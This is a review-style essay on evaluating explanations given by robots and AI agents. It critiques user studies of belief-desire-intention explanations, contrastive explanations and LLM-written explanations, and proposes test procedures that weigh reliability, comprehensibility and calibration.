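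Some of these researchers suggested combining goals and beliefs in one explanation. In 2024, Kopecka, Such and Luck tested that suggestion in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, a study of 468 people in the UK with hypotheses registered in advance. Each person read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. The explanations gave a goal, a belief, or both, or merely restated the action. For "The robot prepared a meal", the belief was "It was close to a usual mealtime." Everyone saw seven explanations of each kind, and the researchers rotated the pairings of actions and explanations between groups so that no kind got the easier actions.

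The seven ratings for each kind of explanation add up to a score between 7 and 49. The median was 42 for a goal and belief together, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal and 20 for a restated action. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between beliefs and goals.

Kopecka and colleagues then subtracted each person's score for restated actions from their other scores, and this time beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. The result changed because the test uses the order of each person's scores, and it now ranked three kinds of explanation instead of four. The subtraction itself took the same amount from a person's belief and goal scores, so the gap between them stayed the same. A difference that depends on a change like this is too fragile to base a design on.

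The advantage of combined explanations is much clearer, but they also contain more information. The study didn't test equally long explanations with two beliefs or two goals, so it can't show whether people valued the combination or just the extra detail.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result for goals. Their 33 participants, from several academic institutions, read scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. Most answered three or four of the six scenarios. For each scenario, they rated six explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

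| What the explanation gives | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key contextual factors | 4.38 |
| The key factors and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

Explanations that gave only the goal did badly in Wang's study, although Kopecka's participants found goals almost as useful as beliefs. The results probably differ because Wang's participants often knew the goal already. Someone who has just told a robot to put the cups in the dishwasher learns nothing from hearing that it wants to do so. Kopecka's participants read about isolated actions that nobody had ordered. Together, the two studies support stating the goal only to readers who may not know it.

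Wang and colleagues conclude that redundant detail makes an explanation less useful, but they report no statistical test of the differences between the six kinds of explanation. The gap between 4.38 and 1.59 is far too large to be due to chance, but with only 33 participants, the gap between 4.38 and 4.06 could be.

### Repeated answers from the same person

Wang and colleagues tested statistically whether surprise makes people want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. According to their model, people who weren't surprised at all wanted an explanation about 42% of the time, and people in the middle of the scale about 89%.

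The test treated 120 answers from 33 people as independent, and the paper reports no adjustment for the similarity between one person's answers. Some people want an explanation for almost everything, so their fourth answer adds less information than a new person's first. The published margin of error, from 1.93 to 5.62, is therefore probably too narrow. In a rough worst case, where all of a person's answers count as one, it would run from about 1.2 to 9.1. Surprise would still make people more likely to want an explanation, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain.

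### The bus ticket

Winikoff and Sidorenko tested valuings, which the experiments above did not include. They asked people to imagine a phone assistant called SAM, which knows that its owner can walk home, cycle if a bicycle is available, or take a bus if there is money for it. The owner usually walks or cycles, but today SAM bought a bus ticket without asking.

The longest explanation contained four elements. The first was the beliefs that money was available but a bicycle was not. The second was the valuing, which was that the bus was quicker than walking and that SAM believed speed mattered most to its owner. The third was the desire to allow the owner to catch the bus. The fourth was a link between steps, which was that SAM had to buy a ticket to make the bus journey possible.

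People rated five explanations from 1 to 7 on believability (whether they could imagine a human giving the explanation), acceptability (whether it was a valid explanation of what the software did) and comprehensibility (whether they understood it). They then ranked all five.

| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| Beliefs, valuing, desire and link | Joint second |
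| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |

The explanation with beliefs and a valuing also got the best ratings. It beat each of the others on at least one of the three qualities and never lost to any of them.

Winikoff and Sidorenko used the rankings to estimate how much each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, which means, in effect, that people ranked "beliefs and valuing" above "beliefs only" about 92% of the time. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link cut them by 69%. With only five explanations, each estimate depends on very few comparisons.

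The figure for links is the least certain because only one explanation contained a link, and that explanation was also the longest. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge this and don't recommend leaving links out yet, although Harbers and colleagues also found that people rarely preferred them.

The scenario itself favoured valuings. SAM's owner could still have walked home, and only the valuing explained why SAM chose the bus over walking. The missing bicycle explained why SAM didn't suggest cycling, and the money explained how it could buy a ticket. The experiment therefore supports giving a preference when the agent had another option open, but it doesn't show that people would want one if the bus had been the only way home.

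Winikoff and Sidorenko also argue that explanations with a single element are too short. But their ranking suggests that which elements an explanation includes matters more than how many, since the valuing alone ranked above beliefs and a desire together.

### Purposes on the road

The experiments so far used explanations that researchers had written. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, collected explanations from the public instead. They showed 54 people short animations of traffic, told them where a blue car was heading, and asked them to explain what it did. The prompts asked for different kinds of answer:

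- why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose)
- how the situation influenced the car (mechanism)
- what changes to the scene would make the car act differently (counterfactual)

Another 382 people then rated how detailed, complete and satisfying the 986 explanations were, and whether they helped in judging when to trust the car. The researchers used statistical models that account for repeated answers from the same person, which Wang and colleagues apparently did not do.

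People rated the explanations of purpose significantly higher than the counterfactual ones. The more an explanation seemed to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better people rated it, and this predicted the ratings better than anything else the researchers measured.

The comparison put counterfactual explanations at a disadvantage because their writers had to invent a different scene, and raters then judged the result as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did. The writers also knew where the car was going but the raters didn't, so an explanation that mentioned the destination gave raters new information, as a goal would have done for Kopecka's participants. Because the same person judged both how purposeful an explanation was and how good it was, liking the explanation overall could have raised both ratings.

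The results don't show that explanations citing a purpose are better than those citing a mechanism. In one scene, the car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. An explanation that it acted to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, and one that the pedestrians and the sharp turn made it slow down scored 4.78.

Gyevnar and colleagues told half the writers that the car was self-driving and the other half only that it was a car. Both groups were equally likely to refer to mental states. This supports using such terms for machines, at least in that people do so unprompted. It is weaker evidence about how people rate the explanations, because the questions to the raters always described the car as self-driving.

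Counterfactuals may also be more useful than these ratings suggest. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne on an app that decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told that the person would have been under the limit after three units than when told that five units had put the person over it. Counterfactual explanations have also helped people predict a system's behaviour better. The result may not carry over to driving, which is much more complicated than an alcohol limit, and satisfaction ratings can't show whether it does.

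### The same behaviour in different words

Explanations of purpose and explanations of mechanism differ in both information and wording, so comparing them doesn't show whether mental-state words have an effect of their own. To test that, a researcher has to keep the behaviour and the facts the same and change only the words.

*A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for such experiments. A simulated wheeled robot drives round a bookshop or a small house, and a language model describes each trip in terms of the robot's beliefs and intentions, its goals and functions, or its low-level operations. The paper gives sample dialogues but no data from participants, so it isn't evidence of how people react.

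The samples also show that the language model changes the content of the descriptions as well as the wording. When the robot was heading to a bookshelf at coordinates (−1.56, −1.59), the low-level description gave those coordinates as the robot's speeds. In the mental-state style, the robot described a bed as a cosy spot where it could rest. If people trusted one style more than another, these errors and inventions might be the reason. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to check every description against the robot's log first, or write the descriptions by hand.

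### Full, contrastive or no explanation

In his 2026 experiment, Winikoff compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. Contrastive explanations leave out whatever doesn't bear on the choice between the action and an alternative, called the foil. People read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The reported averages imply that, of the 104 people in the analysis, 35 got full explanations, 34 got contrastive ones and 35 got none. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations for each scenario side by side and chose between them.

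Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. For full explanations, the paper gives medians of 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone in one place, but swaps them in another. Full explanations have the lowest median for both systems in either version. Contrastive explanations lead them by 0.5 for both systems in the first version, and by 0.33 for the robot and 0.67 for the drone in the second.

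The statistical evidence is good for the robot (p = 0.009) and borderline for the drone (p = 0.042). The strictest correction for running two tests lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, which the drone result does not meet. The drone result is significant under Holm's method, a less strict correction that Winikoff uses elsewhere in the paper.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. People without explanations had median trust of 3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone, slightly below the contrastive group and above the full group. This doesn't show that explanations had no effect, because an experiment with about 35 people per group has a good chance of detecting only quite large differences, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

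After each scenario, Winikoff also asked participants whether the system had done what it should. The table gives the p-values for the side-by-side choices and for two comparisons of these answers.

| Scenario | Side-by-side preference | Correctness: contrastive or full | Correctness: full or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive (0.0016) | Contrastive higher (0.005) | Not significant |
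| 2. Robot mixes them by hand | Contrastive (0.0001) | Contrastive higher (0.040) | Not significant |
| 3. Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | Full (0.0036) | Not significant (0.069) | None higher (0.010) |
| 4. Drone with a low battery heads for the charger | Full (below 0.0001) | Not significant (0.079) | None higher (0.012) |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | No clear preference (0.29) | Not significant (0.079) | Not significant |
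| 6. Drone heads for the depot | No clear preference (0.81) | Not significant (0.95) | Not significant |

With six tests of the same hypothesis, the significance threshold for each should fall to 0.05/6, or about 0.008. All four clear preferences, two for contrastive explanations and two for full ones, remain significant after this correction. The higher confidence in the robot's correctness remains significant in scenario 1 but not in scenario 2. People's sense of how well they understood the system favoured contrastive explanations only in scenario 2 (p = 0.041), and that result is no longer significant.

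The most surprising result also fails. In scenarios 3 and 4, people who read full explanations were less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff corrected these figures for comparing three groups, but not for testing six scenarios. Whether explanations can lower confidence is still worth testing again. Winikoff mentions a 2019 study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a health-support system's recommendations.

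If the effect is real, it occurred in the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one. An explanation people prefer can apparently still give them doubts about the system. Winikoff points to an experiment by Amitai and colleagues in which preference and effectiveness also diverged.

The foil may explain the preference in scenario 4, as Winikoff suspects it does for the pancake. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescue worker, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. Most readers would probably wonder why it wasn't guiding the worker, but the contrastive explanation addressed why it wasn't already charging, which was that it hadn't reached the station.

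### Problems with the data

Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who passed his attention checks because they gave inconsistent answers about trust. He asked about trust after every scenario and again, with more questions, after each system. He removed anyone whose two results differed by at least two points out of ten. But a person could lose trust in the robot over one action and still trust it overall. If full explanations caused more such differences, the exclusions would have removed different kinds of people from different groups. Reporting the results with and without these 27 people would show whether the exclusions affected the findings.

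The coding of the answers about correctness is unclear. The survey form numbers "yes" as 1, "no" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, but the paper treats higher numbers as more confidence and doesn't describe any recoding. If the form's numbering applied, the contrastive group's average of 2.85 in scenario 1 would mean that at least 29 of 34 people were unsure whether a pancake robot should take ingredients from a cupboard. That is implausible, so Winikoff probably recoded the answers with "yes" as the highest number. If he didn't, the paper misinterprets its results on correctness.

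The wording of the explanations also affects the comparison. In scenario 1, the full explanation includes both "I have not collected the ingredients" and "I have not collected everything I need". People might have liked it more if these overlapping statements had been merged. In scenarios 5 and 6, the full explanation misstates the drone's task. The experiment therefore compares contrastive explanations with the full explanations that this software and its translator produced, which may be worse than full explanations need to be.

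When each group rated only one kind of explanation, the two kinds got similar scores for quality and level of detail. The clear preferences appeared only when people saw both. Side-by-side comparison makes people notice differences, but outside an experiment a user normally sees only one explanation.

### What readers bring with them

People differ in how much they trust machines before they read any explanation. In Winikoff's experiment, general trust in technology correlated with trust in the pancake robot (0.52) and the drone (0.38). In the bus-ticket study, it correlated with trust in SAM (0.46).

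Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that general trust influences trust in SAM but doesn't determine it. They argue that the influence can't run the other way because people answered the general questions before they encountered SAM. But in their description of the survey, those questions come after SAM, so people's impressions of SAM could have affected their answers. The statement they used to measure trust, "I trust SAM because it can provide me a relevant explanation for its actions", also combines two claims, so a person who trusts SAM for another reason has no good way to answer.

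Kopecka and colleagues looked at reader characteristics in more detail. People who thought the robot was more rational found explanations more useful whether they gave beliefs, goals or both. People who thought it was more autonomous gave higher ratings to explanations that included a belief, but not to those that gave only a goal. People who tend to attribute events to an interaction between a person and their surroundings gave higher ratings to explanations that combined beliefs and goals.

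Readers' personalities had small effects. One extra point for rationality, on a seven-point scale, raised the total for belief explanations by 0.84, while the medians for combined explanations and restated actions were 22 points apart. The content of the explanation mattered far more than the reader's personality, so a designer would gain more from including both a goal and a belief than from tailoring explanations to each reader.

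The direction of these effects is also unclear. People described the robot as rational or autonomous after reading 28 explanations of its behaviour, so good explanations may have made it seem rational. People with a more positive attitude to the robot gave higher ratings to every kind of explanation, including the restated actions, which contained no reasons. Usefulness ratings therefore partly measure how much the reader likes the robot.

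### A better test

The experiments share a limitation that more participants wouldn't fix. They present the agent's behaviour as sensible, or at least don't systematically include mistakes. If a system is always right, more trust always looks like an improvement, and a tester can't distinguish a reader who judges the system well from one who believes everything.

In a hypothetical study, a tester shows nurses a delivery robot that acts correctly on half its trips.

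| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept a right action as right | 80% | 75% |
| Nurses accept a wrong action as right | 60% | 30% |
| Correct judgments overall | 60% | 72.5% |

A study that included only the right actions would find that the explanation lowered confidence from 80% to 75%, much as Winikoff found in scenarios 3 and 4. The tester might well remove the explanation. But the results for the wrong actions show that it made nurses much better at noticing mistakes.

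A test that could detect this would go as follows:

1. Measure people's general trust in technology before they learn about the robot.
2. Assign them at random to one of four groups, which get no explanation, a placebo of similar length, a full explanation or a contrastive one.
3. Show everyone the same trips, half of them right and half wrong, with enough information to check the robot's reasons. Some mistakes should come from a false belief, such as an outdated report about the lift, and others from a bad rule, such as abandoning urgent medicine to recharge a half-full battery.
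4. Before any explanation appears, ask everyone what they expected the robot to do instead. The contrastive group then gets an answer about that foil, provided it was an action the robot could have taken.
5. Ask whether the robot acted correctly, and how sure they are.
6. Hide the explanations and ask what the robot would do in altered cases, for instance with a working lift or a different load.
7. Leave satisfaction and trust questionnaires until the end, so that they can't influence the judgments.

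Different explanations may work best for the two tasks, and a single score would hide this. Winikoff mentions a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but made them better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

The tester should name the main comparisons in advance, correct for the number of tests, and use a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person and differences between trips. Before any correction for multiple comparisons, the test needs about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two groups. Four groups would require about 400 people, fewer than Kopecka and colleagues recruited online.

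## What to do when the criteria conflict

Improving an explanation on one criterion often makes it worse on another. A designer who adds causes to make an explanation complete also makes it longer. Fluent wording can make readers more confident without making them more accurate. Words like "wanted" and "believed" are easy to understand even when nothing in the system corresponds to them. A tester can detect each of these conflicts, but some show up only in unusual cases or when the system is wrong.

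### Complete or short

In an agent with a large goal-plan tree, one action may depend on dozens of conditions. A reader who is given all of them has to remember them and work out which ones matter. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* treats completeness and compactness as in direct conflict, and cites research in which people who had to decide quickly were less interested in how the model works as a whole and preferred less distracting information. These preferences don't establish the length at which readers stop understanding an explanation, and neither does Winikoff's finding that some full explanations lowered people's belief that a system had acted correctly.

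A tester can check whether an explanation is too long by asking readers one question about each stated cause. If they answer well about the first three and guess about the rest, the explanation is too long for them. It is also too long if readers predict the system's behavior just as well, and faster, from a version with half the causes.

Shortening an explanation can also make it less reliable. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* describes a popular method that approximates a complex model with a small decision tree or a few rules, which usually makes the result easier to understand but reduces its fidelity. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that an explanation can have high fidelity without mentioning every factor behind a decision, so a short version with a good fidelity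 score and no false statements may still omit something important.

Omissions are easy to miss because a simple explanation works in most cases. Suppose the delivery robot turns back from a broken lift only when it carries refrigerated medicine, and otherwise waits. Its screen shows "I turned back because the lift was out of order." A tester asks a nurse to predict what the robot will do on 100 trips. The lift is broken on 20 of them, and the robot carries refrigerated medicine on five of those 20. If she expects it to turn back whenever the lift is broken, she will get 85 of the 100 trips right, but only five of the 20 with a broken lift. The tester should report scores separately for each condition, including conditions that the explanation doesn't mention.

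### Fluent text and misplaced confidence

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that score well as writing also help with decisions. They trained a model to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use and used its forecasts for 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained the forecasts in at most 200 words of plain language, based on SHAP values, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a forecast. In an earlier study, explanations by these two models had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility.

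The same two models then simulated non-expert readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In the comparisons below, they always had the SHAP values, with or without an explanation.

| Experiment and task | Correct, without explanation | Correct, with explanation | Mean confidence out of 5, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81, 3.92 |
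| 2. The same, with a placebo group | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) | 3.81, 3.95 (placebo 3.90) |
| 3. Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97, 4.00 |
| 4. Estimate the error after five worked examples, which did or didn't include explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57, 3.57 |
| 5. Say whether the forecast is reliable: normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98, 3.99 |
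| 5. The same: corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82, 3.89 |

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in the first four experiments, but they may still have helped. Three of the four estimated effects were positive, and the margins of error were wide. In the third experiment, for example, an explanation could plausibly have multiplied the odds of a correct answer by anything from 0.79 to 2.37.

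Estimating the error may also have been the wrong task, because an account of what produced a forecast may contain little information about how wrong the forecast will be. Lukassen and colleagues sorted errors into four sizes, and 29 of the 60 forecasts had "medium" errors. A judge that always answered "medium" would have been right about 48% of the time in the first two experiments and 45% in the fourth, which is better than these judges did with or without explanations.

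The evidence on confidence is mixed. In the first experiment, the judges' average confidence in their wrong answers was 3.46 when they saw only the inputs and the forecast, 3.83 when they also saw the SHAP values and the model's error statistics, and 3.90 when they also saw an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not significant (p = 0.62). In the second experiment, which repeated that comparison, the increase was significant (p = 0.002).

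The placebo was an explanation written for a different week. It also raised confidence, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and didn't differ significantly from the increase with the real explanation (p = 0.12). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text says. Their data fit that conclusion, but also a somewhat larger effect for real explanations. In the third experiment, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with explanations than without.

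The fifth experiment produced the clearest result. The researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with figures that were implausible for the season, very low in winter and very high in summer, then generated new forecasts and explanations. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. Most of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, whose rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o flagged few forecasts either way (5% without an explanation and 0.8% with one).

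According to Lukassen and colleagues, these explanations faithfully described the SHAP values. If so, an accurate account of the model's calculation made a worthless forecast look sensible. The explanations would have passed a reliability test, as well as a user test with normal data, where they did no harm. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, but they haven't tested this.

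The judges were two models, both now old, rather than people. Each judged explanations written by itself or the other, and all the data came from one household's electricity use. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would sway people more than models. It might sway them less, since a person could notice at once that the winter figures were absurd.

### Experts and lay readers on the facts

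For *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues took 20 exchanges in which someone had questioned a system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk. Each exchange had an answer built from a fixed template, and the researchers had an OpenAI model write a second one. (The paper gives the model as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another.) In 2025, nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5.

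Experts and lay readers both found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates, but they differed on factual correctness. Experts rated the templates 4.54 and the language model 3.82. Lay readers rated them 3.59 and 3.79, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.42), so they didn't notice the problems that the experts saw.

The gap was widest for answers about which inputs had mattered most, where experts gave the templates 4.55 and the language model 2.35. These answers were based on a bar chart whose direction the designers had reversed to make it easier for lay people. The language model had instructions about the reversal but sometimes read the chart the usual way, so it got the direction of an effect wrong. Lay readers also rated the language model lower than the templates on these answers, though not significantly, and still preferred the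 language model's answers overall.

The experts' ratings aren't a reliable measure of correctness either. On factual correctness, agreement within each group was close to chance (0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay readers, where 1 is perfect agreement), even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three raters who agreed most. The raters also compared each answer with the explanation data they were given, not with the model itself.

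A better check is to compare the claims in the fluent version with those in its source, as with BDI explanations. To find out whether readers would notice an error, the tester can reverse one claim and leave the rest of the text unchanged. If readers are just as confident in the altered version, their confidence comes from the prose. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers' confidence also rose with the length of an explanation, so the two texts should be equally long.

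### Easy words that may describe nothing

People can understand a robot's explanation "I prefer the east lift" without training. They know how someone with a preference behaves, so they can predict a good deal from it. But the explanation can mislead them if the software has no preference. Suppose the software has a list of lifts with the east one at the top, and takes the first that is free. A nurse who reads the explanation may expect the robot to wait a minute for the east lift when it is busy, but the robot will take the west one at once.

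A word like "wants" or "intends" in an explanation may come from an algorithm that infers preferences from choices, or from a language model that adds it for style. When an agent's workings are hidden, whether the explanation names an intention can depend on the commitment threshold somebody chose. User studies of belief-desire-intention explanations found that people use these terms readily and often like them, but didn't test whether the terms mislead readers about systems that have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

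The tester can ask an engineer to point to the stored entry or rule that "prefer" stands for. If there isn't one, the tester can find cases in which a real preference and the actual mechanism would lead to different actions, and ask readers to predict what the robot will do. Readers who do well on ordinary trips but badly on these cases understand the word "prefer" but not how the robot works. Here the explanation can be changed to "I try the east lift first", which is true and just as easy to read.

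### Matching the criteria to the use

Stumpf, Teso and Daly conclude in *Explainability in Focus* that it is rarely feasible to optimise for every criterion at once, so testers have to set priorities for each use. Their report covers a spring 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, held at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. One speaker there had counted nearly 250 proposed properties of explainable AI in 160 publications.

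The report sets priorities among the criteria for three uses, including model improvement and auditing. For people improving a model, it recommends measuring whether they make better repairs with explanations than without, and it gives little weight to end users' satisfaction. For auditors, it requires actual understanding, faithful and stable explanations, and coverage of as many cases as possible, and it treats reliance as irrelevant. It also requires auditors to report trust in the system, which is odd, since an auditor may distrust a system precisely because the explanations revealed its faults.

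The third use is decision support. In the report's example, a nurse must choose which patient gets the one free intensive-care bed, first alone and then with an AI system's ranking. The AI is right 80% of the time, and the researchers would report results separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

The table below adapts this approach to four uses.

| Use | What must be true | What readers should be able to do | What to check when the system is wrong |
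|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Changing the stated cause changes the output, and no major cause is missing | Find a planted fault | Whether their repair also works on new cases |
| Contesting a decision | The stated grounds decided this case | Say what would have reversed the decision | Whether they contest wrong decisions more often than right ones |
| Supervising an agent | The stated belief and goal led to the action | Predict the next action | How often they stop wrong actions, and right ones |
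| Learning | The facts and rules taught are correct | Solve new problems without help | Whether they repeat the system's mistakes |

### A procedure for deciding

1. **Name the use.** Write down who will read the explanation and what they will decide with it.
2. **Set a minimum for reliability.** Do this before seeing any scores, and reject every explanation that falls below it. If an explanation cites beliefs and goals, test those as well.
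3. **Compare the remaining explanations on comprehensibility.** Use the task from the table, and include a group without an explanation.
4. **Check calibration on cases where the system is wrong.** Reject an explanation that makes readers worse at spotting them, even if it improves their results overall.

Reliability comes before comprehensibility because a false explanation does more harm when people understand it. Stumpf and colleagues also want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before they run user studies. They give no figure for how reliable it has to be, but the tester can estimate one from the consequences. If acting on a true explanation gains G and acting on a false one loses L, readers break even when the share of true explanations is

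L / (G + L)

If a nurse saves five minutes by acting on a robot's real reason and loses 20 by acting on a false one, the minimum reliability is 20 / (5 + 20), or 80%, the point at which the time saved equals the time lost. Someone with only one chance to appeal against a decision has much more to lose from a false explanation, so the minimum should be higher.

The minimum shouldn't automatically include stability. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* notes that stability can conflict with faithfulness when the model's decisions are unstable. If the robot treats near-identical trips differently, a faithful explanation will vary too, and a constant one would hide the fault.

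Calibration should be tested separately because readers can pass a comprehension test and still accept bad outputs. The test needs many wrong outputs, but for a study of medical images, Stumpf and colleagues advise including three mistakes among 20 images, since participants who see more may lose trust in the system. A tester can learn little about any one participant from three mistakes, so the study needs many participants, and they should see different mistakes.

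Testers should keep the results of each step separate. Speith and Langer distinguish tests of the explanation, of the reader's understanding and of the final goal, such as better decisions or justified trust. If testers measure only the final goal and the explanation fails, they won't know whether it was false or unclear, or whether readers ignored it. A success can also mislead them, since readers may trust an output more merely because it appears to have a justification.

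### A choice between two explanations

Suppose a hospital wants explanations that help nurses supervise its delivery robot. Explanation A is a fixed template filled in from the robot's log. Explanation B is friendly prose that a language model writes from the same log. A tester checks 200 explanations of each kind for reliability, then tests both kinds on nurses. All the scores in this example are invented.

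| Criterion | Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stated cause passes the change test | 92% | 70% |
| Comprehensibility | Correct predictions of the robot's next action | 74% | 82% |
| Calibration | Correct decisions to accept or stop an action | 79% | 89% |
| BDI content | Explanation gives both a belief and a goal | 75% | 95% |
| Average | | 80% | 84% |

B scores highest on average and on three of the four criteria, but it fails the second step of the procedure because its reliability is below the 80% minimum. With 200 explanations, the margin of error is only about six points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

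The average lets B make up for false explanations by being clear and complete. B would stay ahead until its reliability fell below 54%, when nearly half its explanations would be false. The BDI score makes this worse, because B gains points for stating a belief and a goal whether or not the robot had them. Different weights could put A first, but then the tester's choice of weights would decide the winner.

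The calibration score is also misleading here. The robot acts correctly on 90 of every 100 trips. With A, nurses accept 72 of those 90 actions and stop seven of the ten wrong ones, which makes 79 correct decisions. With B, they accept 86 and stop only three, which makes 89. B scores higher, even though nurses stop fewer wrong actions with it, because the robot is usually right and B makes nurses more willing to agree with the robot.

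B leads to 14 fewer needless interventions than A but lets through four more wrong actions. A is therefore better if a wrong action is more than three and a half times as bad as a needless intervention. This is probably true for a robot carrying urgent medicine, but it may not be for one delivering clean towels.

If nurses who read A predict the robot's behavior no better than nurses who see no explanation, the hospital should use neither explanation. If A helps but reads badly, the designers can rewrite the template and test the new wording for reliability, since Feustel and colleagues found that errors can enter at that stage.

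### The case against a fixed order

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that whether something counts as an explanation depends on who is asking and what they want to do. A true answer can be useless to the person who asked, as in Miller's spider and octopus example. The paper therefore requires only that an explanation be accurate and truthful enough for its context. It gives the example of a doctor who leaves out biological details that would confuse or needlessly worry a patient.

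The paper deliberately leaves open how much truth an explanation needs. One answer is to set a minimum that depends on how the explanation will be used. This would allow the doctor's choice, as long as what she leaves out wouldn't change the patient's decision.

In some uses, though, the minimum reliability is close to zero. Suppose an engineer can test a suggested cause in one minute, and a correct suggestion saves an hour. The formula gives 1 / (60 + 1), or about 2%. A method that is usually wrong but quick to read could then be better than a reliable one that takes half an hour to follow, so comprehensibility deserves more attention than reliability. This works only because the engineer checks every suggestion before acting on it.

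At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. A sound argument is enough for a student learning why a chemical reaction gives off heat, so the tester should check its facts and reasoning, not whether it matches what the system did. But an argument of this kind would mislead a person contesting a loan refusal, who needs the grounds the system used, even if better ones exist. Explanations that don't report how the system reached its answer should be labelled as such.

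It can also make sense to test comprehensibility before reliability. Testing reliability may require access to the model and days of repeated runs, while five nurses can show in an afternoon that a draft explanation is unreadable. That draft can be dropped first, as long as drafts the nurses score highly are still tested for reliability.
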